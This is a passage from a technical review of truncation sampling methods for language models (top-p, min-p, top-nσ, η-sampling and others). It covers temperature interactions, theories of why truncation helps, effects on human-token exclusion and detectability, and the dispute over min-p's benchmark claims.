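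Mirostat uses feedback to adjust K, the number of tokens it keeps, as the text grows. The user sets a target for how surprising the text should be, and K rises when the text has become too predictable and falls when it has become too surprising. Mirostat can therefore keep different sets of tokens from the same next-token distribution, depending on the tokens drawn earlier. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a target of 5.0. It describes Mirostat as a method that adjusts temperature, but Hewitt and colleagues classify it as a truncation rule, as do Khanbayov and Kurban.

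### Cutoffs based on logits

In *Top-nσ*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2024) examined the logits of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The great majority formed a bell curve, and a few outliers far above it accounted for most of the probability. In one example, the highest logit was about ten standard deviations above the mean. Tang and colleagues interpret the bell curve as noise and the outliers as the model's information about the next token.

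Top-nσ keeps every token whose logit is within n standard deviations of the highest logit. In the five-token example σ is 0.98, so with n = 1 the cutoff is 2.81 − 0.98 = 1.83. This keeps A and B, with logits of 2.81 and 2.12, and removes C, at 1.61. Tang and colleagues rejected the alternative of keeping every token more than three standard deviations above the mean, because the gap between the highest logit and the mean is largest when the model is most confident, which is when the fewest tokens should be kept.

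Min-p also sets a cutoff at some distance below the highest logit. The condition p(v) ≥ b × p_max is the same as z(v) ≥ z_max + ln b, so b = 0.1 allows a distance of 2.30. Top-nσ with n = 1 allows a distance of σ, so at T = 1 it is equivalent to min-p with b = e^(−σ), a threshold that varies with the spread of the logits. For σ = 1.9, which Tang and colleagues call typical, b is 0.15, slightly stricter than min-p with b = 0.1.

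Ding and colleagues object that this spread depends mainly on tens of thousands of irrelevant tokens. If the background logits spread out, top-nσ admits more candidates even when the top logits haven't changed. Their rule, min-k, divides each drop between consecutive sorted logits by its rank, so that drops near the top count for more, and cuts where the result is largest. In the five-token example, the drops are 0.69, 0.51, 0.76 and 0.85. Dividing by rank gives 0.69, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.21, so the rule cuts after A. Without this weighting, it would cut before E, where the original drop is largest.

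The weighting can make min-k cut too early in flat distributions. In the invented flat example, the logits fall by 6.65 between the last suitable token and the first unsuitable one, but the weighted drop is only 0.003 because the fall occurs at rank 2,000. If the highest logit exceeded the second by as little as 0.01, min-k would cut there and keep one token. Ding and colleagues added the term τ/R to prevent such collapses. But with τ = 3.0, the term yields two or more tokens only if the range of logits is at most 1.5. If the highest logit is ten standard deviations above the mean and σ is 1.9, the range is at least 19. The term should therefore almost never take effect in a real model, which would explain why removing it made no difference on the structured reasoning tasks that Ding and colleagues tried.

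### Keeping the top of the sorted list

Every rule in the table except locally typical sampling keeps the most probable tokens and discards the rest. Top-k and the later rules of this kind differ only in how they choose the number of tokens to keep at each step.

Khanbayov and Kurban call this the prefix property and infer from it that, when any two such rules are applied to the same distribution, one of the resulting sets contains the other. If the smaller set has retained mass Z₁ and the larger one Z₂, the total variation distance between the two truncated distributions is 1 − Z₁/Z₂. For top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.85 in the five-token example, the distance is 1 − 0.75/0.90 ≈ 0.17, which is the probability that top-p gives to C, the only token that top-p keeps and top-k removes. Khanbayov and Kurban checked nearly a billion recorded cutoffs for this nesting and found no exceptions.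 They did not run Mirostat and classified it from its published description.

Locally typical sampling is an exception because it sorts tokens by a different quantity, and it can exclude the most probable token. With τ = 0.2, Khanbayov and Kurban found that this happened at 8.8% of 2.8 million recorded steps, with rates from 2.5% to 24.3% depending on the model and task. It can happen even with a distribution as simple as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The entropy is 1.09 nats, the negative log probabilities of the two less likely tokens are closer to that value, and the rule excludes the most probable token for any τ up to 0.6.

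At least two other methods are exceptions. Top-W ranks tokens by a score that combines probability with distances between the model's token vectors. XTC, short for "exclude top choices", removes likely tokens to make writing less predictable.

### Temperature before or after truncation

Users often set both a temperature and a truncation rule, and programs differ in which they apply first. According to Roush and colleagues, three widely used programs for running open models, Hugging Face Transformers, vLLM and SGLang, apply temperature first. llama.cpp truncates first by default. The order affects only which tokens remain. If both orders keep the same tokens, the final probabilities are identical because the extra rescaling cancels out.

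In the five-token example at T = 2, A, B and C together hold only 0.78 of the probability, so top-p with p = 0.85 keeps four tokens, with final probabilities of 0.38, 0.27, 0.21 and 0.14. If truncation comes before temperature, top-p keeps A, B and C as before, and their final probabilities are 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24. Min-p with b = 0.1 has a threshold of 0.035 at T = 2 and keeps all five tokens, since even E has a probability of 0.09. E is below the threshold at T = 1 but is kept from about T = 1.22 upward.

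Min-p keeps a token v when p(v)/p_max is at least b. Temperature raises this ratio to the power 1/T, so in terms of the original probabilities the condition becomes p(v)/p_max ≥ b^T. Raising the temperature therefore also loosens the truncation, often without the user knowing it. For example, min-p with b = 0.1 at T = 2 keeps the same tokens as min-p with b = 0.01 at T = 1, and at T = 3 the equivalent value is 0.001.

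Top-p loosens much faster, because it keeps adding tokens until their total probability reaches p. In the earlier example with ten sensible tokens and 50,000 unsuitable ones, the sensible tokens hold only 37% of the probability at T = 1.5, so top-p with p = 0.9 would admit about 42,000 unsuitable tokens. Min-p with b = 0.1 would still keep only the ten sensible tokens at this temperature and up to about T = 5.2.

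Measurements on real models show the same pattern. Roush and colleagues report these median numbers of tokens kept per step, from ten models with temperature applied first:

| Rule | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 2 | about 90,000 |
| Top-H, α = 0.4 | 1 | 54 |
| p-less | 1 | 21 |
| Min-p, b = 0.1 | 1 | 14 |
| Top-nσ, n = 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a sentence that attributes rainbows to the refraction, reflection and dispersion of light. Their model gives the word "light" a probability of 98.3% at T = 1 but 34.4% at T = 3. At T = 3, top-p raises the probability only to 38.2%. Min-p keeps just "light" and "sunlight", with probabilities of 80.9% and 19.1%.

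Top-nσ keeps the same set at every temperature. Tang and colleagues prove this by noting that division by T shrinks every logit, the highest logit and the standard deviation by the same factor:

z(v)/T ≥ z_max/T − n(σ/T)

⇔ z(v) ≥ z_max − nσ (multiplying both sides by T > 0)

In the five-token example at T = 2, the logits of A, B and C are 1.41, 1.06 and 0.81 and σ is 0.49. The cutoff is 0.92, so A and B survive as before. However, part of the stability in the table arises because top-nσ often leaves only one candidate, in which case temperature has no effect. The median of one token means that top-nσ was equivalent to greedy decoding at half or more of the steps.

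Ding and colleagues also claim that min-k is invariant to temperature, but their proof covers only the search for the largest weighted drop. The other term, τ/R, depends on temperature, since dividing the logits by 2 halves R. In the five-token example, 3.0/2.81 rounds down to 1 with the original logits, while 3.0/1.41 rounds down to 2 at T = 2. Min-k is invariant only because the published procedure chooses the set from the unscaled logits and applies temperature afterward. Any truncation rule applied in that order is invariant.

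Roush and colleagues tested whether this change of order would keep text from collapsing at high temperatures. Four models wrote long texts under both orders, and a language model rated passages from 1 to 10. At T = 3, texts from Top-H, min-p and p-less scored 1.1–1.2 with temperature first and 4.1–4.6 with truncation first, about the same as at T = 1. On tasks with fixed scoring rules, such as converting a web page into a table, truncating first raised min-p's score from 15% to 25% at T = 2, and raised the score of top-p with p = 0.95 from 1% to 25% at T = 1.5. Three of the researchers had also helped to develop min-p, but the test held each rule constant and varied only the order. The results are strong evidence that high temperature damages text mainly by admitting bad tokens, and much less by evening out the probabilities of good ones.

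In the rated texts, the change of order only partly helped top-p, because the set it keeps at T = 1 already extends far into the tail at uncertain steps. The change cannot help top-k, since temperature never alters which k tokens are most probable. Top-k is still unsafe at high temperatures. In the peaked distribution above, the 46 unsuitable tokens that k = 50 keeps have a combined probability of about 1 in 100,000 at T = 1 and 1 in 63 at T = 2, which is enough to make an error likely within a few sentences.

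Below T = 1 the effect reverses, and temperature makes truncation stricter. At T = 0.5, top-p with p = 0.85 keeps two of the example's tokens instead of the three it keeps at T = 1, and min-p with b = 0.1 keeps two instead of four. Many default temperatures are below 1. The same settings, such as T = 0.6 and p = 0.9, can therefore produce more varied text in llama.cpp than in vLLM, even with the same model and prompt.

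## Why removing unlikely tokens helps, and what it loses

If bad tokens hold 0.5% of the probability at every step, a 200-token response has a 1 − 0.995^200 = 63% chance of containing at least one. To keep that chance below 5%, bad tokens would have to hold less than about 0.026% of the probability at each step. Truncation reduces the risk by giving the tokens it removes zero probability.

This arithmetic doesn't explain why bad tokens get so much probability, or why they would be the unlikely ones. Researchers have proposed four explanations, based on different assumptions about the model's errors.

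### Smoothing

For each token v in the training text, training penalizes the model by −ln p(v). The penalty grows without limit as p(v) approaches zero, so a model that cannot tell which tokens are impossible does best by giving all of them a little probability. Hewitt and colleagues describe the result as a mixture:

p(v) = λ p\*(v) + (1 − λ) u(v)

Here p\* is the true distribution of the next token, which gives many tokens zero probability, and u is a nearly uniform "smoothing" distribution. The weight λ is close to 1, for example at least 0.8. On this view, truncation is an attempt to undo the smoothing and recover the set of tokens with nonzero probability under p\*.

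A token with zero probability under p\* gets all of its probability from u. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, λ is at least 0.8, and u is never more than 1.5 times the uniform value, such a token can have a probability of at most 0.2 × 1.5 / 50,000 = 0.000006. Any token above this limit must have nonzero probability under p\*.

Hewitt and colleagues demonstrate the damage with a 5-gram model, an older type of language model that uses phrase counts to predict each word from the previous four. Its text was locally coherent without smoothing, but with uniform smoothing it turned into gibberish as soon as the model drew a word from the uniform distribution u. The last four words had then never occurred in sequence in the training data, so the model could only draw the next word from u as well.

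Testing the idea on neural networks requires knowing the true probabilities of sentences, which are unknown for English. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell therefore used an artificial language in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022). They trained a network on 1.5 million web sentences and treated its output distribution as the language, so they could calculate the exact probability of any sentence. New models trained on a million sentences from this language gave unseen sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the shortfall but did not eliminate it.

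The missing probability had gone to malformed text. When LeBrun and colleagues damaged sentences with up to 30 random swaps, deletions, insertions and substitutions, the model overestimated the probability of the heavily damaged versions. This is good evidence for smoothing, although the artificial language is probably less structured than a real one. However, the model already gives too little probability to rare but well-formed sentences, and truncation makes many of them impossible by banning unlikely tokens.

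η-sampling depends on a further assumption, that smoothing is weaker when many next tokens are plausible. Hewitt and colleagues call this probably their most tenuous assumption. LeBrun and colleagues offer some support, since their models learned high-entropy languages more accurately, but they compared whole languages, not individual steps within one. The assumption that u is nearly uniform also fits practice poorly. Typical thresholds for ε-sampling, 0.0003 to 0.002, are 50 to 300 times the limit calculated above. If thresholds that high are necessary, much of the misplaced probability must be concentrated on particular wrong tokens.

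### Errors forced by the output layer

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) identifies a source of such concentrated errors. GPT-2 computes each token's logit as the inner product of a context vector and a token vector. These vectors have roughly a thousand entries, while the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The model therefore cannot set every logit independently, and it cannot represent some distributions however long it trains. Researchers call this limit the softmax bottleneck.

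If token C's vector lies exactly halfway between those of A and B, C's logit is always the average of theirs. The model then cannot give A and B a probability of 0.50 each and C zero, even when those are the correct probabilities. Giving A and B equal logits gives C the same logit, so in a three-token vocabulary each token gets one third.

A table of log-probabilities with a row for each token and a column for each context has rank at most d + 1, where d is the length of the vectors, so every column is a combination of at most d + 1 basic patterns. If describing real language takes more patterns, some error is unavoidable.

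Finlayson and colleagues also prove that a threshold can remove every impossible token if the model's errors are small enough. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ, so that p(v) ≥ e^(−δ) p\*(v) for every token. Because probabilities sum to one,

p(v) = 1 − Σ_(u≠v) p(u) ≤ 1 − e^(−δ) (1 − p\*(v)) ≤ p\*(v) + 1 − e^(−δ)

No token's probability can therefore be too high by more than 1 − e^(−δ), so a threshold of that size removes every token whose true probability is zero.

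The proof holds whatever causes the errors, but its condition is strict. For a threshold of 0.0009, the model must give every token at least 99.91% of its true probability. If it gives one token 10% less than its true probability, the guaranteed threshold rises to 0.1, which would exclude most of the vocabulary at almost every step. Real models are unlikely to be accurate enough for the theorem to justify the thresholds in use.

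A second result uses the bottleneck itself. If training has fully minimized the usual loss, the average token vector, weighted by probability, is the same under the model's distribution and the true one. If every distribution with this average gives a token some probability, that token must be a genuine option. In an example with three tokens, the vectors are the single numbers 0.55, 0.71 and 0.29, and the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. Finlayson and colleagues also assume that no true probability exceeds 1.9 times the model's. The distribution 0, 0.70 and 0.30 satisfies both conditions, so the first token might be an error. Every distribution that satisfies them gives the second and third tokens some probability, so those two must be genuine options. The resulting rule, basis-aware sampling, rejects the first token at 33% and keeps the third at 17%, which no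 probability threshold could do.

In pilot tests with GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues scored texts with MAUVE, an automatic measure of how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human ones. No method was best across all four model sizes. At strict settings, a basis-aware version of η-sampling beat the ordinary version at every size, for example by 89.6 to 87.1 with GPT-2 XL. At one strict setting, however, human raters chose the basis-aware version in 48% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 47%. MAUVE scores rose as the researchers included more of the equations that follow from the bottleneck, which suggests that the bottleneck causes some real errors.

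It is much less clear that the bottleneck is the main cause. Finlayson and colleagues acknowledge that overestimation probably has many sources, and that the bottleneck has not been a central concern in developing larger models. They suggest truncation may have hidden the problem.

### A game against the worst case

Chen, Hagrass and Klusowski (2024), in *Decoding Game*, make no assumption about where errors come from, only about their size. They imagine two players, Strategist and Nature. Strategist chooses a distribution q for the next token. Nature sees q and then chooses the true distribution p\*, which may differ from the model's distribution p by at most a budget c in total variation distance. Strategist wants tokens that are probable under p\*, and Nature wants the opposite:

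max over q, min over p\*, of Σ q(v) ln p\*(v), where TV(p\*, p) ≤ c

Nature can reduce the true probability of any token with p(v) ≤ c to zero. Since ln 0 is minus infinity, Strategist must never choose such a token, which means truncating the tail. If c is zero, the best strategy is greedy decoding. When c is larger, spreading the choice over several tokens can be better, because Nature cannot undermine all of them at once.

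The best strategy is approximately an ordinary truncation rule. It keeps a token v if p(v) > c and

Σ p(u) ln [p(u) / p(v)] ≤ c

where the sum runs over the tokens more probable than v. It then rescales the remaining probabilities by a common factor. Chen and colleagues prove that, among objectives of this general form, only the logarithm makes a common factor the right choice to a first approximation. They criticize the bottleneck theory for leaving this rescaling unexplained.

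The game's exact solution is greedy decoding far more often than its purpose would suggest. The solution keeps the second most probable token only if c is at least the difference between the top two probabilities and less than the second probability. In the running five-token example, A has probability 0.50 and B has 0.25, so c would have to be both at least 0.25 and less than 0.25. This is impossible, so Strategist always picks A. The same happens whenever the top token is at least twice as probable as the next, as it often is in real text. The objective does not reward variety, so randomness is useful only as protection against Nature.

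In their experiments, Chen and colleagues dropped the condition p(v) > c and set c to 0.95 or 0.99. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so these values would let Nature replace almost the entire distribution. With c = 0.95, the approximate rule keeps A, B and C in the example, because the sum is 0.73 for C and 1.42 for D. At temperatures of 1.5 to 2.5, the rule had the best or joint best MAUVE score on four of six models, by at most 0.007. These results barely test the theory, because its assumptions exclude the settings used. Solving the game for whole responses would also take far too much computation, so Chen and colleagues solve it one step at a time. Their solution is optimal only among strategies that cannot look ahead.

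### Less recall, more precision

In *On the Efficacy of Sampling Adapters*, Meister and colleagues start from a contrast between training, which rewards recall (covering everything people might write), and generation, which needs precision (producing only good text). One bad response can leave a lasting impression on a user, but users may not notice that the system can never produce a particular response, especially if it can produce one that differs only by an interchangeable word.

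Cross-entropy can measure either property, depending on the order of its arguments:

H(p₁, p₂) = −Σ p₁(v) ln p₂(v)

Forward cross-entropy, H(reference, model), penalizes the model for missing tokens that are possible under the reference distribution, while reverse cross-entropy, H(model, reference), penalizes it for choosing tokens that are unlikely under that distribution.

Suppose the reference gives the five tokens probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.09 and 0.01. Without truncation, the model's forward cross-entropy is 1.35 and its reverse cross-entropy is 1.31. Top-k with k = 2 lowers the reverse value to 1.01 because it prevents sampling tokens that are rare in the reference. The forward value becomes infinite because the reference sometimes produces C, D or E, which now have zero probability under the model.

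Perplexity has the same problem, so it cannot measure any benefit from truncation. If a rule bans even one token that a human writer used, the perplexity of the whole text is infinite. Meister and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding 0.000001 to each probability and rescaling, but each banned token in the text still adds about 13.9 nats to the loss. If a rule keeps 92% of the probability, rescaling lowers the loss on each permitted token by only 0.08 nats.

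They tested temperature, top-k, top-p, η-sampling and locally typical sampling over wide ranges of settings, on two sizes of GPT-2 and a small GPT-Neo model. At each position in human-written web text, they compared the altered distribution with either the token that came next or the distribution from GPT-J, a better model with about 50 times as many parameters as the two smallest models tested. For each setting, they also generated 1,000 continuations of up to 512 tokens and scored them with MAUVE.

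With both references, stronger settings generally raised forward cross-entropy and lowered reverse cross-entropy, as the theory predicts. But intermediate settings gave the best MAUVE scores. For the three models with GPT-J as the reference, correlations with MAUVE show that precision alone is not enough for good text quality. A negative correlation means text quality improved as the distance from the reference fell.

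| Measure | Correlation with MAUVE |
|---|---|
| Reverse cross-entropy | −0.11 to 0.08 |
| Forward cross-entropy | −0.41 to −0.55 |
| Total variation distance | −0.73 to −0.77 |
| Reverse KL divergence | −0.73 to −0.80 |

Reverse cross-entropy, the purest measure of precision, had almost no correlation with text quality. It is lowest when the model always picks the token most likely under the reference distribution, which makes the text repetitive. Reverse KL divergence correlated most strongly with quality. It subtracts the entropy of the model's distribution from reverse cross-entropy, so it also rewards variety. This evidence favors balancing precision and recall.

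GPT-J is an imperfect stand-in for human language, and the results depended on the reference used. Stronger truncation settings generally increased total variation distance from GPT-J but reduced it from the actual next tokens. Meister and colleagues have no clear explanation for the reduction, and they used no human raters. Their account also explains less than the others because it describes the trade-off in truncation but not why unlikely tokens tend to be bad.

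### How probable is good text?

Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) apply the idea behind locally typical sampling to whole texts in *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation*. They propose that a text seems human when its information content, −ln P(y), is close to the entropy of human text. Quality should then rise with probability up to a point and fall beyond it.

Meister and colleagues tested this with a GPT-2 model trained further on stories and a summarization model trained on news. Neither model was trained on human preferences, a kind of training that introduces a separate trade-off between reward and probability under the prior model. For each task, five people rated 200 texts from each decoding method, including greedy decoding, beam search, plain sampling, top-k and top-p. The researchers estimated the entropy for each prompt by drawing 100 samples from the model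 and averaging their information content.

Human-written texts and the best-rated generated texts clustered around this entropy, while the worst-rated texts were mostly much more probable. Texts within one standard deviation of the entropy had significantly higher average ratings than texts outside that range. This is strong evidence that text can be too probable. Truncation is supposed to help when text is too improbable, but the ratings provide little evidence about this because fewer than 5% of the rated texts were on the improbable side.

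Holtzman and colleagues measured the perplexity of text generated by GPT-2 Large and found that plain sampling produced text less probable than human writing, while greedy decoding produced text far more probable. Moderate truncation brings the samples closer to the human level, and severe truncation makes them more probable than human writing. Plain sampling reproduces the model's own entropy by definition, so that entropy is a poor target when the model is inaccurate.

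### The human choices that truncation rules out

People also use unlikely words. Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often truncation would have excluded the words people chose. They used the same five open models, with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters, and the same 5,261 passages from books, Wikipedia and news as in their measurements of retained mass. At each position, they checked whether a truncation rule would keep the writer's actual next token. The exclusion rate is the share of these tokens that the rule would remove. Measuring it doesn't require generating text or knowing why the writer chose a word.

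| Rule | Human tokens excluded | Model probability removed |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18.8% | 18% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8.1% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 29.6% | 28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 4.7% | 4% |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0003 | 4.2% | 4% |
| ε-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 6.7% | 6% |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 5.3% | 5% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.2 | 54.9% | 54% |
| Locally typical, τ = 0.9 | 8.8% | 8% |

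At common settings, truncation excludes roughly one in twelve of the tokens that people used. Human tokens had a median rank of 1 or 2 in the model's list, but their mean rank was between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text. In every model, some setting of ε-sampling and some setting of η-sampling excluded fewer human tokens than top-p with p = 0.9 while keeping a smaller set on average.

The two columns are almost equal, which counts against the simplest version of the smoothing theory. If the models gave the tail too much probability in total, people would choose tail tokens less often than the models predict, but people chose them at least as often. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that matching averages do not show that the models are accurate.

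A model can give unlikely tokens the right total probability but distribute it badly among them. Suppose writers choose an unusual but apt word 8% of the time. If the model can't predict which word they will choose, it does well in training by spreading that 8% over thousands of candidates, most of them unsuitable. A random draw from these candidates will then usually be bad, even though the writer's choice was good. This explanation fits the results of LeBrun and colleagues, whose models gave too little probability to rare good sentences and too much to damaged ones. It would also explain why removing unlikely tokens can prevent many bad choices but also exclude some good ones.

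Truncation often prevents a model from producing the particular noun or verb in a human sentence, though the model can nearly always produce the sentence's grammar. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three sizes of GPT-2, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, but only 12.0% of those in function words, such as articles and prepositions. With k = 50, the rates were 24.4% and 2.7%.

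Some of these models had probably seen the books and Wikipedia articles in training, which would make the writers' choices look more predictable than they are. One news passage from January 2026, later than any of the models' training data, had exclusion rates of 24.6% for GPT2-XL and 14.8% for Qwen2-7B at k = 10. These rates don't suggest a dramatic difference from the news average of 15.7%, but they come from only one passage.

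### Consequences for variety and detection

Unlike temperature, truncation removes an unusual word from every response that reaches the same point, so drawing more samples cannot bring it back. If exclusions were independent, a rule that bans 8% of human tokens would leave only about 1.5% (0.92^50) of 50-token human passages possible. Exclusions can cluster, so the true share may differ considerably. A user may still find good substitutes for the missing words, and the exclusion rate does not measure their quality. Hewitt and colleagues warn that rare names and topics are especially at risk.

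Truncation can also remove the token that would end a loop. After heavy repetition, the repeated token can be the only one that top-p keeps. Hewitt and colleagues took the openings of 101 Wikipedia biographies and repeated the last three tokens five more times. GPT-2 Large continued the repetition in 47% of its completions with top-p, 26% with η-sampling and 23% with ε-sampling. In an extreme case, a rule could keep removing the end-of-text token, so the response never ends.

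The missing words may also make machine text easier to recognize. Garcés Arias and colleagues collected about 1.86 million texts from six open models under 59 decoding settings and trained simple classifiers to tell them from human writing. The classifiers used only two features, the average log-probability of the text under another model and the variety of its short word sequences. On average, they ranked a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one about 97% of the time. A classifier trained on machine text from GPT2-XL alone did almost as well on five newer models as classifiers trained on those models' own texts, so the signal is not specific to one model.

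Looser truncation made detection harder. The detection success rate fell from 98.8% to 92.4% as k rose from 1 to 15, and from 97.8% to 93.5% as p rose from 0.6 to 0.95. This does not prove that the excluded tokens are responsible, because strict settings also cause repetition. The software's default settings may also have added truncation.

A cleaner test applied each rule on its own to two models. For Qwen2-7B, rules that excluded fewer human tokens always made the text harder to detect, and the best rule lowered the detection success rate by 14 to 16 percentage points compared with top-p at p = 0.9. Results for GPT2-XL were inconsistent. With ε = 0.0003, the exclusion rate fell from 9.2% to 6.1%, but one classifier did 1 point better and another did 10.5 points worse. Exclusion therefore seems to be one cause of detectability, though how much it contributes seems to depend on the model.

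Text can be hard to detect as machine-written without being good. Across 300 texts that people had rated for quality, the ratings did not correlate significantly with a classifier's estimate that a machine had written the text. Incoherent text can match the variety of human writing because random words rarely repeat. Garcés Arias and colleagues did not measure the quality of the harder-to-detect texts from ε- and η-sampling, so their test does not show how many of the recovered tokens were apt words rather than mistakes.

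## How much the choice of truncation rule matters

Papers that introduce a truncation rule usually report that it beats older ones. The gains can come from the rule itself, its settings, the temperature or chance. The most detailed public dispute about this concerns min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most likely token's. Nguyen and colleagues presented min-p in 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference.

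### The case for min-p

Nguyen and colleagues compared rules at fixed temperatures because users typically pick one temperature. One of their benchmarks was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that models answer by writing out their working. The table shows the percentage of problems that two models answered correctly, with top-p at 0.9 and min-p at 0.05 or 0.1.

| T | Mistral 7B, top-p | Mistral 7B, min-p | Llama-3.1-8B, top-p | Llama-3.1-8B, min-p |
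|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 | 83.2 | 83.3 |
| 1.0 | 27.7 | 30.9 | 80.4 | 80.4 |
| 1.5 | 0.7 | 18.4 | 48.4 | 67.3 |
| 2.0 | 0.0 | 6.2 | 0.1 | 32.2 |
| 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

At T = 1.5 and T = 2, min-p scored far higher than top-p but still well below greedy decoding, which scored 39.4% with Mistral and 84.9% with Llama. At T = 3, both rules scored almost zero. Llama's highest scores over ten temperatures from 0 to 5 hardly differed, at 85.06% with min-p and 84.91% with top-p, a gap of two questions out of 1,319. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, Mistral at T = 2 scored 26.3% with min-p and 6.5% with top-p. Guessing would score 25%, so with min-p the model still produced answers, but they were little better than guesses.

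For creative writing, GPT-4 Turbo compared each rule's texts with plain samples at T = 1. When the rules were also run at T = 1, min-p won 52.0% of the comparisons and top-p won 50.4%, each with a margin of error of 3.7 points. The best min-p result, 56.5% at T = 1.5, fell to 52.9% in a run with the same settings and a different random seed.

Nguyen and colleagues also asked people to rate stories by Llama 3 70B for quality and diversity, each from 1 to 10. The 54 participants who passed attention checks rated three stories per condition at T = 1, 2 and 3, with a "low diversity" setting (top-p at 0.1, min-p at 0.2) and a "high diversity" setting (top-p at 0.9, min-p at 0.05). The first version of the paper concluded from a single test on the pooled ratings that min-p scored higher than top-p "across all settings".

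### The reanalysis

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) reexamined the ratings and found that the original paper had left out the third of them that were for plain sampling. For the high-diversity setting, they compared min-p with plain sampling and with top-p on both scales at all three temperatures, which makes twelve tests. If twelve independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. The Bonferroni correction compensates by lowering the threshold for each test to 0.05/12, or about 0.4%. Five of the twelve tests significantly favored min-p before this correction and one did afterward, for quality compared with plain sampling at T = 3.

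Much of the pooled result came from the low-diversity setting. Top-p with p = 0.1 keeps a single token whenever the most likely one has a probability of at least 0.1. This makes it almost greedy, so its three stories are nearly alike. At T = 1, participants rated their diversity at 2.4, compared with 7.0 for top-p with p = 0.9. Changing p therefore changed the score by 4.6 points, while switching from top-p to min-p in the high-diversity setting changed it by 0.7.

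Two rules can differ even when a test finds no significant difference between them. In the high-diversity setting, min-p had the higher average in all twelve comparisons, by 0.06 to 0.74 points. But all participants read the same three stories per condition, so an advantage this small may come from those stories rather than from the rule.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the benchmark claims, tuning every rule equally. Equal tuning matters because the best of many tries tends to beat the best of a few, even when the rules are equally good. If random error in each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten equally good settings will score about 1.5 points higher than a single one, on average. In the creative-writing comparison, Nguyen and colleagues tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p, and about ten times as many as for plain sampling.

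The new experiment tested nine open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, each before and after instruction training. It combined 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 with six settings each of top-k, top-p and min-p, also included plain sampling, and used three random seeds throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues then randomly drew the same number of settings for each rule, up to 100, and compared the best scores. The experiment took about 6,000 hours on Nvidia A100 processors.

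Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also titled *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reports that the choice of rule made little difference for 15 of the 18 models and that top-p did better for the other three. Nguyen and colleagues objected that the prompt format, which came from their own published notebook, suited only Llama models. With the standard format, min-p did best for two Gemma 2 models, and little else changed. One of the two analyses compared min-p's best score with the best score from any of the three other methods, which gave those methods three times as many tries in total. The other analysis did not put min-p at this disadvantage and led to the same conclusion.

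This is strong evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best score a model can reach on GSM8K. It is weaker evidence about how the rules compare at T = 2, because a search over temperatures compares each rule at its best temperature, and many of the models scored highest at low temperatures.

### The reply

Nguyen and colleagues answered mainly by revising their paper. They added the missing ratings and replaced the claim about all settings with one about advantages "especially at higher temperatures". They also withdrew the statement that 54,000 GitHub repositories used min-p, a figure that came from a text search with many false positives. The revised paper still concludes that min-p is better in both quality and diversity. Schaeffer objects that the changes came after peer review ended.

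The most substantial part of the reply is a second human study. In the first study, the software applied temperature after truncation, so a high temperature could not change which tokens any rule kept. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this order to Hugging Face Transformers, although Roush and colleagues list that library among the programs that apply temperature first. For the new study, Nguyen and colleagues applied temperature first, showed one full-length story per condition and told participants to penalize incoherence.

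At T = 1, min-p's average quality was 7.3 or 7.6, depending on the setting, and top-p's was 7.2 or 6.7. At T = 2, min-p at 0.05 scored 6.0 and top-p at 0.95 scored 1.4. At T = 3, min-p at 0.1 scored 5.8 and top-p at 0.9 scored 1.2. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p pulls ahead only where its own scores are lower than at other settings, so it doesn't help a user who wants good stories.

That argument partly depends on one disputed number. The revised paper gives min-p a diversity score of 7.8 at T = 2, the highest in the study. If this is right, a user could trade some quality for more diversity. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the published data give 5.8, in which case min-p wouldn't offer that trade. Either way, the score can't measure how much several stories differ, because there was only one story per condition.

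The two sides disagree less about min-p's benefit at high temperatures than about its benefit in general. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that there is weak evidence of a benefit at high temperatures, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that quality at those temperatures may be lower than at the best low-temperature settings.

### How far apart two rules can be

Khanbayov and Kurban looked for a way to tell, without another search of that size, how much two rules can differ. Their method relies on the fact that when two rules each keep the top of the sorted list, the tokens kept by one include all those kept by the other. The distance at each step is therefore 1 minus the ratio of the smaller retained mass to the larger. In the five-token example, top-k with k = 2 and top-p with p = 0.85 differ only over token C, and the distance between them is 0.17.

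Nesting also lets both samplers share tokens. Top-p draws first, with probabilities of 0.556 for A, 0.278 for B and 0.167 for C. If the draw is A or B, both samplers use it. If it is C, top-p keeps it and top-k draws again, with probabilities of 0.667 for A and 0.333 for B. Top-k then produces A with probability 0.556 + 0.167 × 0.667 = 0.667, as it would alone. The two samplers differ only when the first draw is C, and no other way of sharing randomness would make them differ less often.

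After the first disagreement, each sampler continues on its own. The probability that they disagree at some point in n steps is

1 − E[r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ]

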